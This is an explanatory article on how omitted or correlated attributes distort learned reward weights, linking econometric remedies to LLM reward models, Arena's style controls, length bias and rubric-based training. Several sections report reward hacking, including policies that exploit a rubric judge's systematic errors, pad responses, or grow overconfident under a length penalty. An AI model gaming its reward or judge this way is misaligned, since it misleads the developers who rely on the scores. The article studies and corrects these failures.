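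*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) found that the importance weights supplied with a benchmark gave lower accuracy than equal weights in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. The paper's explanation is that a criterion affects a comparison through its weight multiplied by the gap between the two responses' scores. A criterion with a weight of 3 and a gap of 0.1 contributes 0.3, while one with a weight of 1 and a gap of 0.8 contributes 0.8. A person who calls accuracy three times as important as tone has not accounted for how widely a particular judge's scores vary. Weights estimated from choices adjust to that variation automatically, but they require labelled comparisons and can overfit when there are few.

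## Omitted attributes and the weights they distort

A weighted sum can also mislead when it leaves out an attribute that people care about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm working near a person. She wants it to keep its distance, so she pushes it away from her body. The robot's reward has an attribute for height above the table but none for distance from people. Her push happens to bring the arm slightly nearer the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

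Under the usual update rule, the robot compares its new path after a push with the old one and changes each weight in proportion to the change in that attribute. It can therefore explain the push only by attributes it already has, even if the person was responding to one it lacks. Tracking its uncertainty doesn't help, because every possibility it considers is a different weighting of the same attributes.

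Bobu and colleagues based their remedy on the effort that a push takes. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known attributes by the same amount. A person who wants the arm lower pushes straight down, so the actual push is close to the smallest one. A person who wants it farther away pushes mostly sideways, which is a wasteful way to lower it. The robot turns the difference into an estimate of the scale:

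μ̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient push, ‖·‖² measures effort, and k is the number of joints, seven for this arm. If the actual effort is 10 and the smallest is 9, μ̂ is 3.5. If the smallest is 1 instead, μ̂ is about 0.4, which means the known attributes hardly explain the push.

The researchers asked 12 people to correct the arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup it held, to learn what values to expect. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot's list included the attribute the person was correcting. The robot then reduces each update according to the probability that the push concerned an attribute missing from its list.

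In a user study, also with 12 people, participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot's list of attributes lacked the relevant one. The new method brought the robot's path significantly closer to the ideal in those tasks and made no measurable difference in the others. Participants also noticed less unintended learning. But the method only protects the existing weights, so when the relevant attribute is missing, the robot still does not learn what the person wanted.

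Developers of language models can't copy this remedy directly. An annotator clicks on response A or B with the same effort whatever the reason, so no one can tell from a single choice whether the reward leaves out the reason for it.

### What omission does to a logit

Suppose an annotator compares two responses. Let x be the difference in length, in hundreds of words, and z the difference in thoroughness. The annotator prefers the first response when

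wx + γz + e > 0

where w is the weight on length, γ is the weight on thoroughness, and e is the usual logistic error. The developer measures length but not thoroughness. Longer responses tend to be more thorough, so write

z = δx + v

where δ is the average gain in thoroughness per extra hundred words, and v is the remaining difference in thoroughness, which is unrelated to length. Assume that v is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. (In this section σ is a standard deviation, not the logistic function.) Substituting for z gives

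(w + γδ)x + (γv + e) > 0.

The weight on length is now w + γδ, because it includes the effect of the thoroughness that comes with length. The rest of thoroughness's effect, γv, is now in the random part of utility.

The larger random part also shrinks the fitted weights, because a logit fixes the spread of the error. To find out by how much, one has to average the logistic curve over the possible values of v. The logistic curve at t is very close to the cumulative normal curve at 0.588t. Averaging a cumulative normal curve over a normal variable gives another cumulative normal curve, flattened by a factor of √(1 + 0.588²γ²σ²). Since 0.588² is 0.346, the estimated weight on length is approximately

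(w + γδ) / √(1 + 0.346γ²σ²).

Suppose first that thoroughness is unrelated to length, so δ is 0. Let w be −0.5 and let γ and σ both be 1, and add accuracy, which has a weight of 1.0 and is unrelated to the other two attributes. The denominator is 1.16, so the estimates are −0.43 for length and 0.86 for accuracy. Both have shrunk towards zero, but one unit of accuracy still makes up for 200 extra words. In a linear regression, omitting thoroughness would have left both weights unchanged and only added noise.

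If δ is 0.8, the estimate for length becomes (−0.5 + 0.8)/1.16, or about +0.26, while the estimate for accuracy stays at 0.86. The reward model therefore gives length a positive weight even though the annotators dislike it. In this example, the sign is wrong whenever δ is above 0.5, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting its sign.

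For forecasting, +0.26 is a reasonable estimate, because an ordinary response with an extra hundred words is usually more thorough and annotators usually prefer it. The estimate becomes a problem when a policy trained on the reward learns to add words without adding substance. A hundred words of padding then raise the reward by 0.26 but lower the annotators' utility by 0.5.

### Omissions by the analyst and omissions in the survey

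Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, derived the shrinkage for two-option choices. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, retraced their argument and checked it by simulation. In each of 100 simulated datasets, 3,000 yes-or-no choices depended on two independent attributes, both with a true weight of 1. Leaving one out reduced the average estimate for the other from 1.00 to 0.66, close to the 0.68 given by the approximation above. The result depended somewhat on the shape of the omitted attribute's distribution, and the estimate fell to 0.61 when that attribute took only two equally likely values.

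However, the remaining attribute's effect on the choice probability, averaged over the sample, was 0.129 per unit in both models. With one attribute missing, the predicted probabilities move towards 0.5, where the logistic curve is steepest, and the steeper slope makes up for the smaller weight. The omission therefore has little effect on an economist's forecast of how a change in the remaining attribute will affect total demand.

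Cramer also warns against comparing weights from models with different amounts of unexplained variation. A developer who adds a relevant, independent criterion to a rubric should expect all the other weights to grow, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Adjusting the penalty τ offsets the shrinkage only if the shrinkage is the same for all kinds of prompt. Suppose thoroughness varies little between answers to trivia questions (σ = 0.5) and a lot between answers to legal questions (σ = 3). If the developer fits a separate model to each, a true accuracy weight of 1.0 is estimated as about 0.96 for trivia and 0.49 for law. With the same τ for both, training would then give accuracy about twice as much weight on trivia as on law, although annotators value it equally in both.

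An attribute can also be hidden from the choosers. Islam, Louviere and Burke (2007), in *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments*, asked students whether they would buy various pizzas and juices. Brand and price always appeared, while seven other attributes, such as delivery time or added sugar, appeared in only some of the 32 versions of the survey. Here, by contrast, hiding an attribute generally made choices more consistent (a larger scale), probably because the students had less to weigh up.

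Hiding attributes had no significant effect on average utility for pizza once the model allowed for this change in consistency, but it had several for juice. Students were more likely to buy juice when the description left out the pack size or the added sugar, and less likely when it left out the percentage of real juice. Islam and colleagues suggest that people may fill such gaps with their own expectations, for instance by assuming that a juice contains little fruit unless the label gives a figure.

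Annotators who see a final answer without its sources may agree with one another more often simply because they have less to consider, so higher agreement is not in itself evidence of better labels. They may also guess at what they can't check, and a confident tone could influence the guess.

Omitting an attribute that people don't care about should not distort the other weights, since γ is then zero. *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys* (2014) supports this with a two-stage survey. The second stage dropped the attributes that respondents had considered unimportant in the first, and the study found no systematic difference in the other valuations.

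### Price and unobserved quality

Price is the most familiar example of the correlated case in economics. Buyers dislike a high price, but it often comes with quality that the economist hasn't measured, much as length came with thoroughness above. Economists call an attribute endogenous when it is correlated with the unobserved part of utility. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, treated the endogeneity of price as one of two central problems in estimating demand for cars, because buyers see characteristics that are missing from the economist's data.

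Petrin and Train (2009), in *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, show how much an omitted attribute can distort the estimated weights. They studied how 11,810 American households in 172 local markets chose among an aerial, basic cable, premium cable and a satellite dish. The data included prices and numbers of channels but not programme quality. An ordinary model gave a price weight of −0.02 for the lowest of five income groups and positive weights for the top three, as if most households preferred to pay more. It also gave a negative weight to the number of cable channels. After a control function correction, the price weight was −0.10 for the lowest group and negative for all five, and the weight on channels became positive.

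Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the price weight, so an error in that weight distorts every money value. Goolsbee and Petrin, in *The Consumer Gains from Direct Broadcast Satellites*, estimated that satellite television was worth about 50 dollars a year to the average buyer. Estimates that ignored unobserved attributes and the endogeneity of prices overstated the gain almost fifteenfold. Petrin and Train (2006), in *Control Function Corrections for Unobserved Factors in Differentiated Product Models*, compared corrected and uncorrected estimates for cars, cable television and margarine, and found a significant bias in the same direction in all three.

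### Instruments and control functions

The correction requires an instrument, a variable that changes the price but is otherwise unrelated to what buyers want. Petrin and Train used the average price that the same cable company charged in other markets. A company with high costs will charge high prices everywhere, but those costs do not make the programmes in any one town better.

They then estimated the model in two steps. First, they used a linear regression to predict each price from the instruments and the observed attributes of the package. The residual, the part of the price the regression could not explain, is likely to be high when a package has attractive features missing from the data. Second, they added this residual to the choice model as an extra attribute, called a control function. It absorbs the part of the price related to unobserved quality, so the price weight depends only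 on the rest. The residual had a positive weight, as one would expect if it stood for quality.

An instrument is valid only if it has no connection with demand except through price, and the data can't fully test that assumption. If a cable company advertises nationally, for example, its prices in other markets may reflect the same advertising that attracts local buyers. Petrin and Train describe such instruments as widely used but controversial. When they replaced theirs with the characteristics of each market's population, the price weight moved in the direction expected if the original instrument had been correlated with some unobserved demand.

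In preference data, an instrument for length would have to make responses longer without affecting annotators' choices in any other way. Randomly asking the model for either 100 or 300 words would not meet this condition, because the longer responses would also be more thorough and the estimate would again combine the effects of length and thoroughness. Asking the model to add padding but no content would come closer to meeting it.

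Berry and colleagues corrected for omitted attributes differently, by giving every product in every market its own constant to represent all its attributes, observed or not. Applied to the television data, this method produced nearly the same price weight, −0.09. But it requires many choices for each product, because the constants are fitted to market shares, which must contain little sampling error. This makes it hard to use on preference datasets, which usually have only one or a few labels for each response.

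Even a perfect correction may not give a developer a good reward. In the length example, it would recover the true weight of −0.5, but the reward would still omit thoroughness. If the policy then shortens a response by a hundred words and the response loses the usual 0.8 units of thoroughness, the reward rises by 0.5 while the annotators' utility falls by 0.3 (0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3). The corrected reward therefore encourages answers that leave out useful material, where the uncorrected one encouraged padding. An economist may need only the price weight, and can leave quality unmeasured once its influence on that weight is gone, but a developer who trains on the estimate also has to measure thoroughness.

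### Reward models that read the whole response

Omitted attributes are less of a problem for a neural reward model than for a model with a short list of attributes. The neural model takes the whole response as input, so it can detect both thoroughness and length without anyone having to list them. Similarly, a robot with no attribute for distance from people can't learn to keep away from them, however many corrections it receives, but a network that takes in the positions of the arm and the person could. Annotators also use information that is not in the text, however, such as what they find when they look up a claim, and this remains an omitted attribute for any reward model.

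A reward model can't separate the effects of attributes that always move together in the data. Suppose every extra hundred words in the training pairs brings exactly 0.8 units of thoroughness, and the true weights are −0.5 per hundred words and 1 per unit of thoroughness. Each extra hundred words then raises the reward by 0.3. Any length weight w and thoroughness weight γ with w + 0.8γ = 0.3 fit the choices equally well, including 0.3 for length and 0 for thoroughness. In practice the correlation is not perfect, so a large enough dataset would favour the true weights, but only the pairs that depart from the 0.8 ratio provide evidence for them. Length may also be easier for a network to compute than thoroughness.

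Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, make the same point about robots that learn a reward directly from raw measurements. If a person shows a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop, the robot could also conclude that the person likes upright cups or curved paths. It needs a large and varied set of demonstrations to rule out these alternatives. They had people teach attributes separately. The person moves the robot's arm several times from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance, in different directions, and the robot learns a measure of closeness from the order of the positions.

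Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested the problem in three simulated robot tasks. They trained neural reward models on about 52,000 comparisons labelled using a known true reward. The models' inputs contained all the information needed to infer that reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

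| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to favour positions farther along that line instead of positions closer to the mouth. Both criteria give the same ranking until the spoon reaches the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the person's head, and the learned reward scored this above successful feeding. The reward model had predicted preferences well because the test pairs contained the same kinds of movement as the training pairs.

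In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving, but the reward model also received the angles and speeds of the joints. Tien and colleagues call such irrelevant inputs distractor features. With them, the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing them greatly improved the policy's performance, almost in proportion to the number removed. Adding inputs to fix one problem can therefore cause another, because each new input may happen to correlate with what people want. Tien and colleagues also found that hiding relevant inputs made matters worse, so removing inputs is a remedy only if the developer knows which ones are irrelevant.

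### Changing one attribute at a time

Economists need instruments because they can rarely set market prices. Developers can rewrite a response to change one attribute and see how the reward changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to add more of one attribute, then rewrote the result to take it out again. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. For each attribute, they used 100 pairs and took the majority vote of three people on each pair.

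The study tested four open reward models and three LLM judges, all since superseded. Across the five attributes, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4 per cent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the majority's more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The models chose the version with a list in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but this strong preference was not a mistake, because people preferred the lists about as often. Each attribute was tested on only 100 pairs, so estimates for a single attribute have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

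On average, having more of one of these attributes correlated at −0.12 with people's choices in the rewritten pairs and at +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The formula predicts this reversal of sign when an attribute gets credit for something that usually accompanies it. The results for jargon fit this explanation well. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose the one with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs, where it came without any extra expertise, but the reward models still favoured it. People may also have noticed the jargon more because little else differed between the two responses.

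To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the training data in which neither response had the attribute in question, added it to the rejected response, and trained the models further on the new pairs. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The improvement was about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon but only 3 for length, which developers can also penalise directly during training.

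For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent, and for sycophancy from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. It rose because each new pair shows the added attribute in the losing response, so the reward model learns to penalize the attribute whether or not people dislike it. This method builds in the developer's view that an attribute is bad, and the size of the penalty depends on how many such pairs the developer adds. To estimate what annotators think of lists, the developer would have to ask them to label the rewritten pairs and train on their answers.

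### Asking about the attributes that the data left open

Labels cost money, so it helps to know which comparisons to ask for. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that has learned from a few demonstrations in which the teacher attended to some attributes and neglected others. For example, someone showing the robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget about people nearby. Unlike the arm in the 2018 example, this robot has an attribute for distance from people, but the demonstrations give misleading evidence about that attribute's weight.

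The method first sorts the attributes into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones. A statistical test on the demonstrations identifies the neglected attributes, and a language model identifies those that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then keeps what it has learned about the well-taught attributes, discards what it has learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights on the irrelevant ones are close to zero. It shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair that should reveal the most about the weights. Since it is now most uncertain about the neglected attributes, most of its questions concern them. It can also tell the person which attributes to focus on.

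In simulations, robots using this method scored 13.0 per cent higher on the true reward after five questions than robots using a standard method, and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. In a study with 12 people, the revised starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. But the researchers told the robot which attribute was neglected, so the study did not test how well the robot could identify it. When the simulated robot wrongly classed a well-taught attribute as neglected, it discarded useful information and started from a worse position. The robot can also ask only about attributes on its list of candidates.

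The explanations also had a drawback. When a person considers only distance from people, the answer does not show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In the simulations with one neglected attribute, explanations helped during the first few questions, but the learned reward got worse with more answers. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named attribute over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not yet tested when to do so.

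## Training against a reward corrected for length

The simplest econometric remedy for an omitted attribute is to measure it and add it to the model as a control. Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, does this for length and formatting. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model with a coefficient for each AI model, then ranks the AI models by those coefficients.

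LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group then running the site added the controls. It measured four attributes of each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each attribute, it divided the difference between the two answers by their sum. An extra 20 tokens therefore counts for a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) and for almost nothing when they have 500 and 520 (0.02). With these values, rescaled, in a list z, the regression becomes

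log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ·z

where β_A and β_B are the models' coefficients and γ holds the weights on style. LMSYS fitted it with different sets of controls.

| Controls | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

If two models are equally good, a one-unit advantage in length raises a model's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 per cent. Adding length to the regression reduces the weight on lists by almost three quarters, because answers with lists tend to be long and the weight on lists had included some of the effect of length.

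With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first.

Each model's coefficient absorbs its average quality, much as Berry and colleagues' constants did for cars. The weight on length is therefore estimated from votes in which one model's answer was longer than usual relative to the other's. If unusually long answers are also unusually thorough, that weight still includes the value of thoroughness. As in the earlier example, suppose that an extra hundred words lowers users' utility by 0.5 but the added thoroughness raises it by 0.8, so the estimated weight on length is about +0.3. If model A usually writes a hundred words more than model B and is more thorough to match, users prefer A in about 57 per cent of votes.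 Subtracting the estimated effect of length gives the two models equal scores, although A is better in substance. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of step-by-step explanations that make an answer both longer and better, and proposes randomised trials.

Arena has since added controls for the number of emojis and for a language model's rating of each answer's tone, which lowered Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two more controls from May 2026, one for an advantage of the left-hand answer and one for models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. In August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard after noticing that style affects votes differently there. A length weight estimated from ordinary chat can therefore be wrong for other kinds of prompts.

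### Length bias in reward models

Reward models often favour long answers too. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example of two explanations for why leaves change colour. One is long, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone", while the other is short and correct. A widely used reward model scored the false answer slightly higher.

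Models trained on such rewards become wordier, whether the developer uses a separate reward model or Direct Preference Optimization. Since 2023, researchers have published methods for separating length from quality. Some change how the reward model learns, and others adjust its scores afterwards. The crudest adjustment subtracts a fixed penalty for each character or token. A more refined one uses locally weighted regression, which fits a flexible curve, to estimate the average reward at each length, and then subtracts that average.

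Shinoda and colleagues tested both on RM-Bench, where the better response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard ones. The reward model from the leaf example chose correctly in 88 per cent of easy pairs and 50 per cent of hard ones. After the locally weighted correction, it chose correctly in 60 per cent of easy pairs and 80 per cent of hard ones. Overall accuracy stayed at 71 per cent, so the correction largely replaced a bias towards elaborate answers with a bias against them.

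The fixed penalty also had mixed effects on trained models. Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on preference data labelled by a small reward model. The penalty shortened the trained model's answers by 28 per cent. On AlpacaEval, its win rate rose from 37.5 to 44.5 per cent when adjusted for length but fell from 47.5 to 40.2 per cent without the adjustment. Neither win rate alone shows whether the shorter answers were better. The adjustment uses the same kind of regression as Arena's, so it can also remove credit for useful detail.

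### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, looked at what else changes when a developer penalises length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Group Relative Policy Optimization, using a reward model with 8 billion parameters and the reward

reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100).

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each value from different random seeds. When λ is 8, an extra hundred tokens lowers the reward by eight points.

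| Measure | Lowest penalty (λ = 0) | Highest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change, so a developer who tested the model only on MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked. The model's tendency to abandon an answer under pressure from the user, a form of sycophancy, did not change significantly.

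Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the deterioration, but how it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the model could no longer gain reward through length and gained it through confidence instead. Phrases such as "I am not certain, but" lengthen an answer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so dropping such phrases raises the reward in two ways. Accuracy might also have fallen because shorter answers leave the model less room to work towards a fact before stating it, though that would not by itself explain why confidence rose. The experiment also covers only one small model and one reward model, and the researchers chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating it.

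Other attributes could also change with length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit. Other users had judged these people to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controls for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophantic answers in this setting, although it had no measurable effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

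### From the audit set to the trained model

Many corrections begin with a fixed set of responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. The developer regresses the reward on length, confidence and other attributes across these responses, then multiplies each response's length by the estimated weight on length and subtracts the result from its reward. If the developer repeats the regression on the same responses with the corrected reward, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. This follows from the algebra of least squares and holds for any reward model.

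The developer then trains a policy on the corrected reward, and the policy writes new responses. To see what can happen, suppose that the reward is 0.5 times length plus 0.5 times confidence. In the starting model's responses, both attributes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/τ), as explained earlier. Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a weighted sum shifts its averages and leaves its spread unchanged. With weights g_L on length and g_C on confidence, the shifts are

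change in length = (g_L + ρ·g_C)/τ

change in confidence = (g_C + ρ·g_L)/τ.

The correction sets g_L to zero and leaves g_C at 0.5. With τ at 1, the correction's effect depends on the correlation in the starting model.

| Correlation (ρ) | Change in length: original reward | Change in length: corrected reward | Change in confidence: original reward | Change in confidence: corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
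| −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.50 |

If longer answers contain more hedging (ρ = −0.5), rewarding length limits the rise in confidence. Removing that reward doubles the rise, even though the weight on confidence stays the same. If longer answers are more confident (ρ = +0.5), removing the reward for length makes both length and confidence rise less.

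Actual reward models are not linear, so even the weight on length can differ between the audit set and the new responses. Lamparth and colleagues retested the locally weighted correction on five reward models. Across the pooled AlpacaEval responses, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the correlation did not disappear. On AlpacaEval, it became negative for the four strongest reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was positive for all five models, and for the four strongest it was larger than before the correction.

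They then used the corrected rewards to pick the best of several responses. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was lower than with the uncorrected reward in two cases and higher in two others. With one reward model, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 percentage points.

The Lucas critique describes a related problem in macroeconomics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one government policy may change under another because people adjust their behaviour. With reward models, the annotators' preferences can stay the same while the responses change, and training makes responses with overestimated rewards more common.

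### What a fixed set of responses cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. The correction succeeds if the true reward, meaning what people want, rises and unwanted attributes other than the target do not change. If the true reward falls or stays the same and another unwanted attribute changes, they call the result reward bias substitution. If the true reward falls and no other unwanted attribute changes, the developer has overcorrected. The true reward can also rise while another unwanted attribute changes, in which case the new bias does not show in an overall score.

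They prove that no score calculated only on the audit set can always distinguish these four results. They construct four starting models and keep the audit set, the reward and the correction the same, so every score on the audit set is identical, but training leads to a different result for each model. Even knowing the true reward of every response in the audit set does not help. The table above gives a simple version of the reason. The correlation in the starting model's responses determines what happens to confidence, and the audit set need not contain any of those responses.

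The proof shows that such failures can occur, but not how often. Drawing the audit set from the starting model would let the developer measure the correlation, which would be enough to predict the changes in the linear example. The prediction would be less reliable for an actual reward model, whose scores may behave differently on the unfamiliar responses that training produces.

A developer can identify the right category by training one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then comparing the true reward and the average of each unwanted attribute in their responses. This test is sufficient because those measurements define the categories. The measurements are hard to make because they require a good measure of the true reward and a list of attributes that might shift. The result applies only to the attributes on that list.

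Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using two starting models. Selecting the best of several responses can replace a full training run. They also recommend reporting how much the correction changes the overall spread of the reward, which affects training but not accuracy on pairs.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the survey team's own retests. One of the two is a method that Fein and Lamparth had helped develop, and it still improved the true reward for four of five reward models. Another 12 works found that responses from a trained policy, or responses selected by the reward, improved, but did not report the other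 attributes needed to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not measure the true reward on either kind of response, and none of the 30 measured confidence on them.

### Rubrics that reward adding more

A rubric can encourage long answers without having a criterion for length. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria. An LLM judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger judges from different companies also graded the responses, but their grades did not affect training.

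Some of the apparent progress came from the training judge's mistakes. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the weighted share of this judge's newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise. The errors were systematic enough for training to exploit, and typically involved accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the response only implied.

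The rubrics also left things out, so a better judge did not solve the problem. On the medical questions, the stronger judges preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original in 85.8 per cent of cases with the rubric, but without it they preferred the original in 78.4 per cent. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

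Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into two groups. The first group, which reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, held 90.2 per cent of the weight. The second group, which require the judge to check that a claim is true or that something is absent, held 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent in the first group and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent in the second. Adding text makes it easy to meet more criteria in the first group, and responses became much longer and contained more false claims.

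The researchers describe this evidence as correlational because they did not retrain with a different balance of weights. They also trained each version only once. The imbalance also appears in HealthBench, whose criteria come from doctors rather than language models. There, the first group holds 76.1 per cent of the weight.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the obvious remedy, giving more weight to the criteria about what to avoid, with several alternatives, using the same starting model and medical dataset. The paper's own method keeps the usual reward for covering the rubric and adds a measure of precision, the share of sentences in a response that are both factually correct and necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the method divides equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence counts as necessary only if it receives enough credit,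 so when a response makes the same point five times, each repetition gets only a fifth of the credit.

The reward is the harmonic mean of coverage (R) and precision (P), 2PR/(P + R). A response with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas a simple average would give it 0.5. GPT-5.4 compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's, without seeing the rubric.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to the starting model | Length relative to the starting model |
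|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| More weight on what to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 3.7 |
| Rubric plus general criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| Coverage and precision combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

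Increasing the weights barely helped, probably because a criterion that forbids a specific error doesn't penalize padding that avoids that error. The two general criteria did mention padding, but each was one yes-or-no judgement on the whole response, added to a long list of rewards for including more. Measuring precision sentence by sentence penalizes every unnecessary sentence. Asking a judge which response was better overall produced nearly the same win rate, but with lower coverage.

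When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean in the reward with a simple average, which lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on the other, precision rose by about 2 percentage points but coverage fell by about 6.

### The best results for corrected rewards

Correcting the reward model itself can also improve the trained policy. Shinoda and colleagues looked for reward-model neurons whose activity rises or falls with five attributes, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. They set those neurons, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, to their median activity. Training Llama 3 8B on labels from the edited small reward model raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5 to 41.9 per cent and the unadjusted rate from 47.5 to 50.1 per cent. Both rates were slightly higher than with labels from an unedited 70-billion-parameter reward model. The answers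 were no shorter than before, so the gain did not come from brevity. The results were less consistent when they trained Gemma 2 9B. With the same small reward model, the adjusted win rate rose by 0.4 points and the unadjusted rate fell by 0.6.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest case for correction. Its method edits only the weights in the reward model's final layer. It first learns a direction in the model's internal state for each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Rewritten responses, such as a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, help separate the attributes. The method then reduces the final layer's weight along each direction as far as it can without losing too much accuracy on held-out preferences. For a new dataset, it applies the edits for the attributes that most affect that dataset's scores, so the developer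 does not have to decide in advance which bias to correct.

Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent on the hard pairs of RM-Bench and from 67.0 to 73.9 per cent on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. It rose from 32.8 to 50.8 per cent on a set of Arena votes in which style conflicts with the voter's choice. The edited reward models therefore rely less on style in the tested pairs. These tests can't rule out an overcorrection, because a reward model that merely penalised long answers could also do well on pairs where the plainer answer is better. The tests also use fixed sets of responses, so Lamparth and colleagues' proof applies to them.

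Liu and colleagues therefore also trained two small models against the original and edited versions of one reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the models' responses from 1 to 10 and scored them for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

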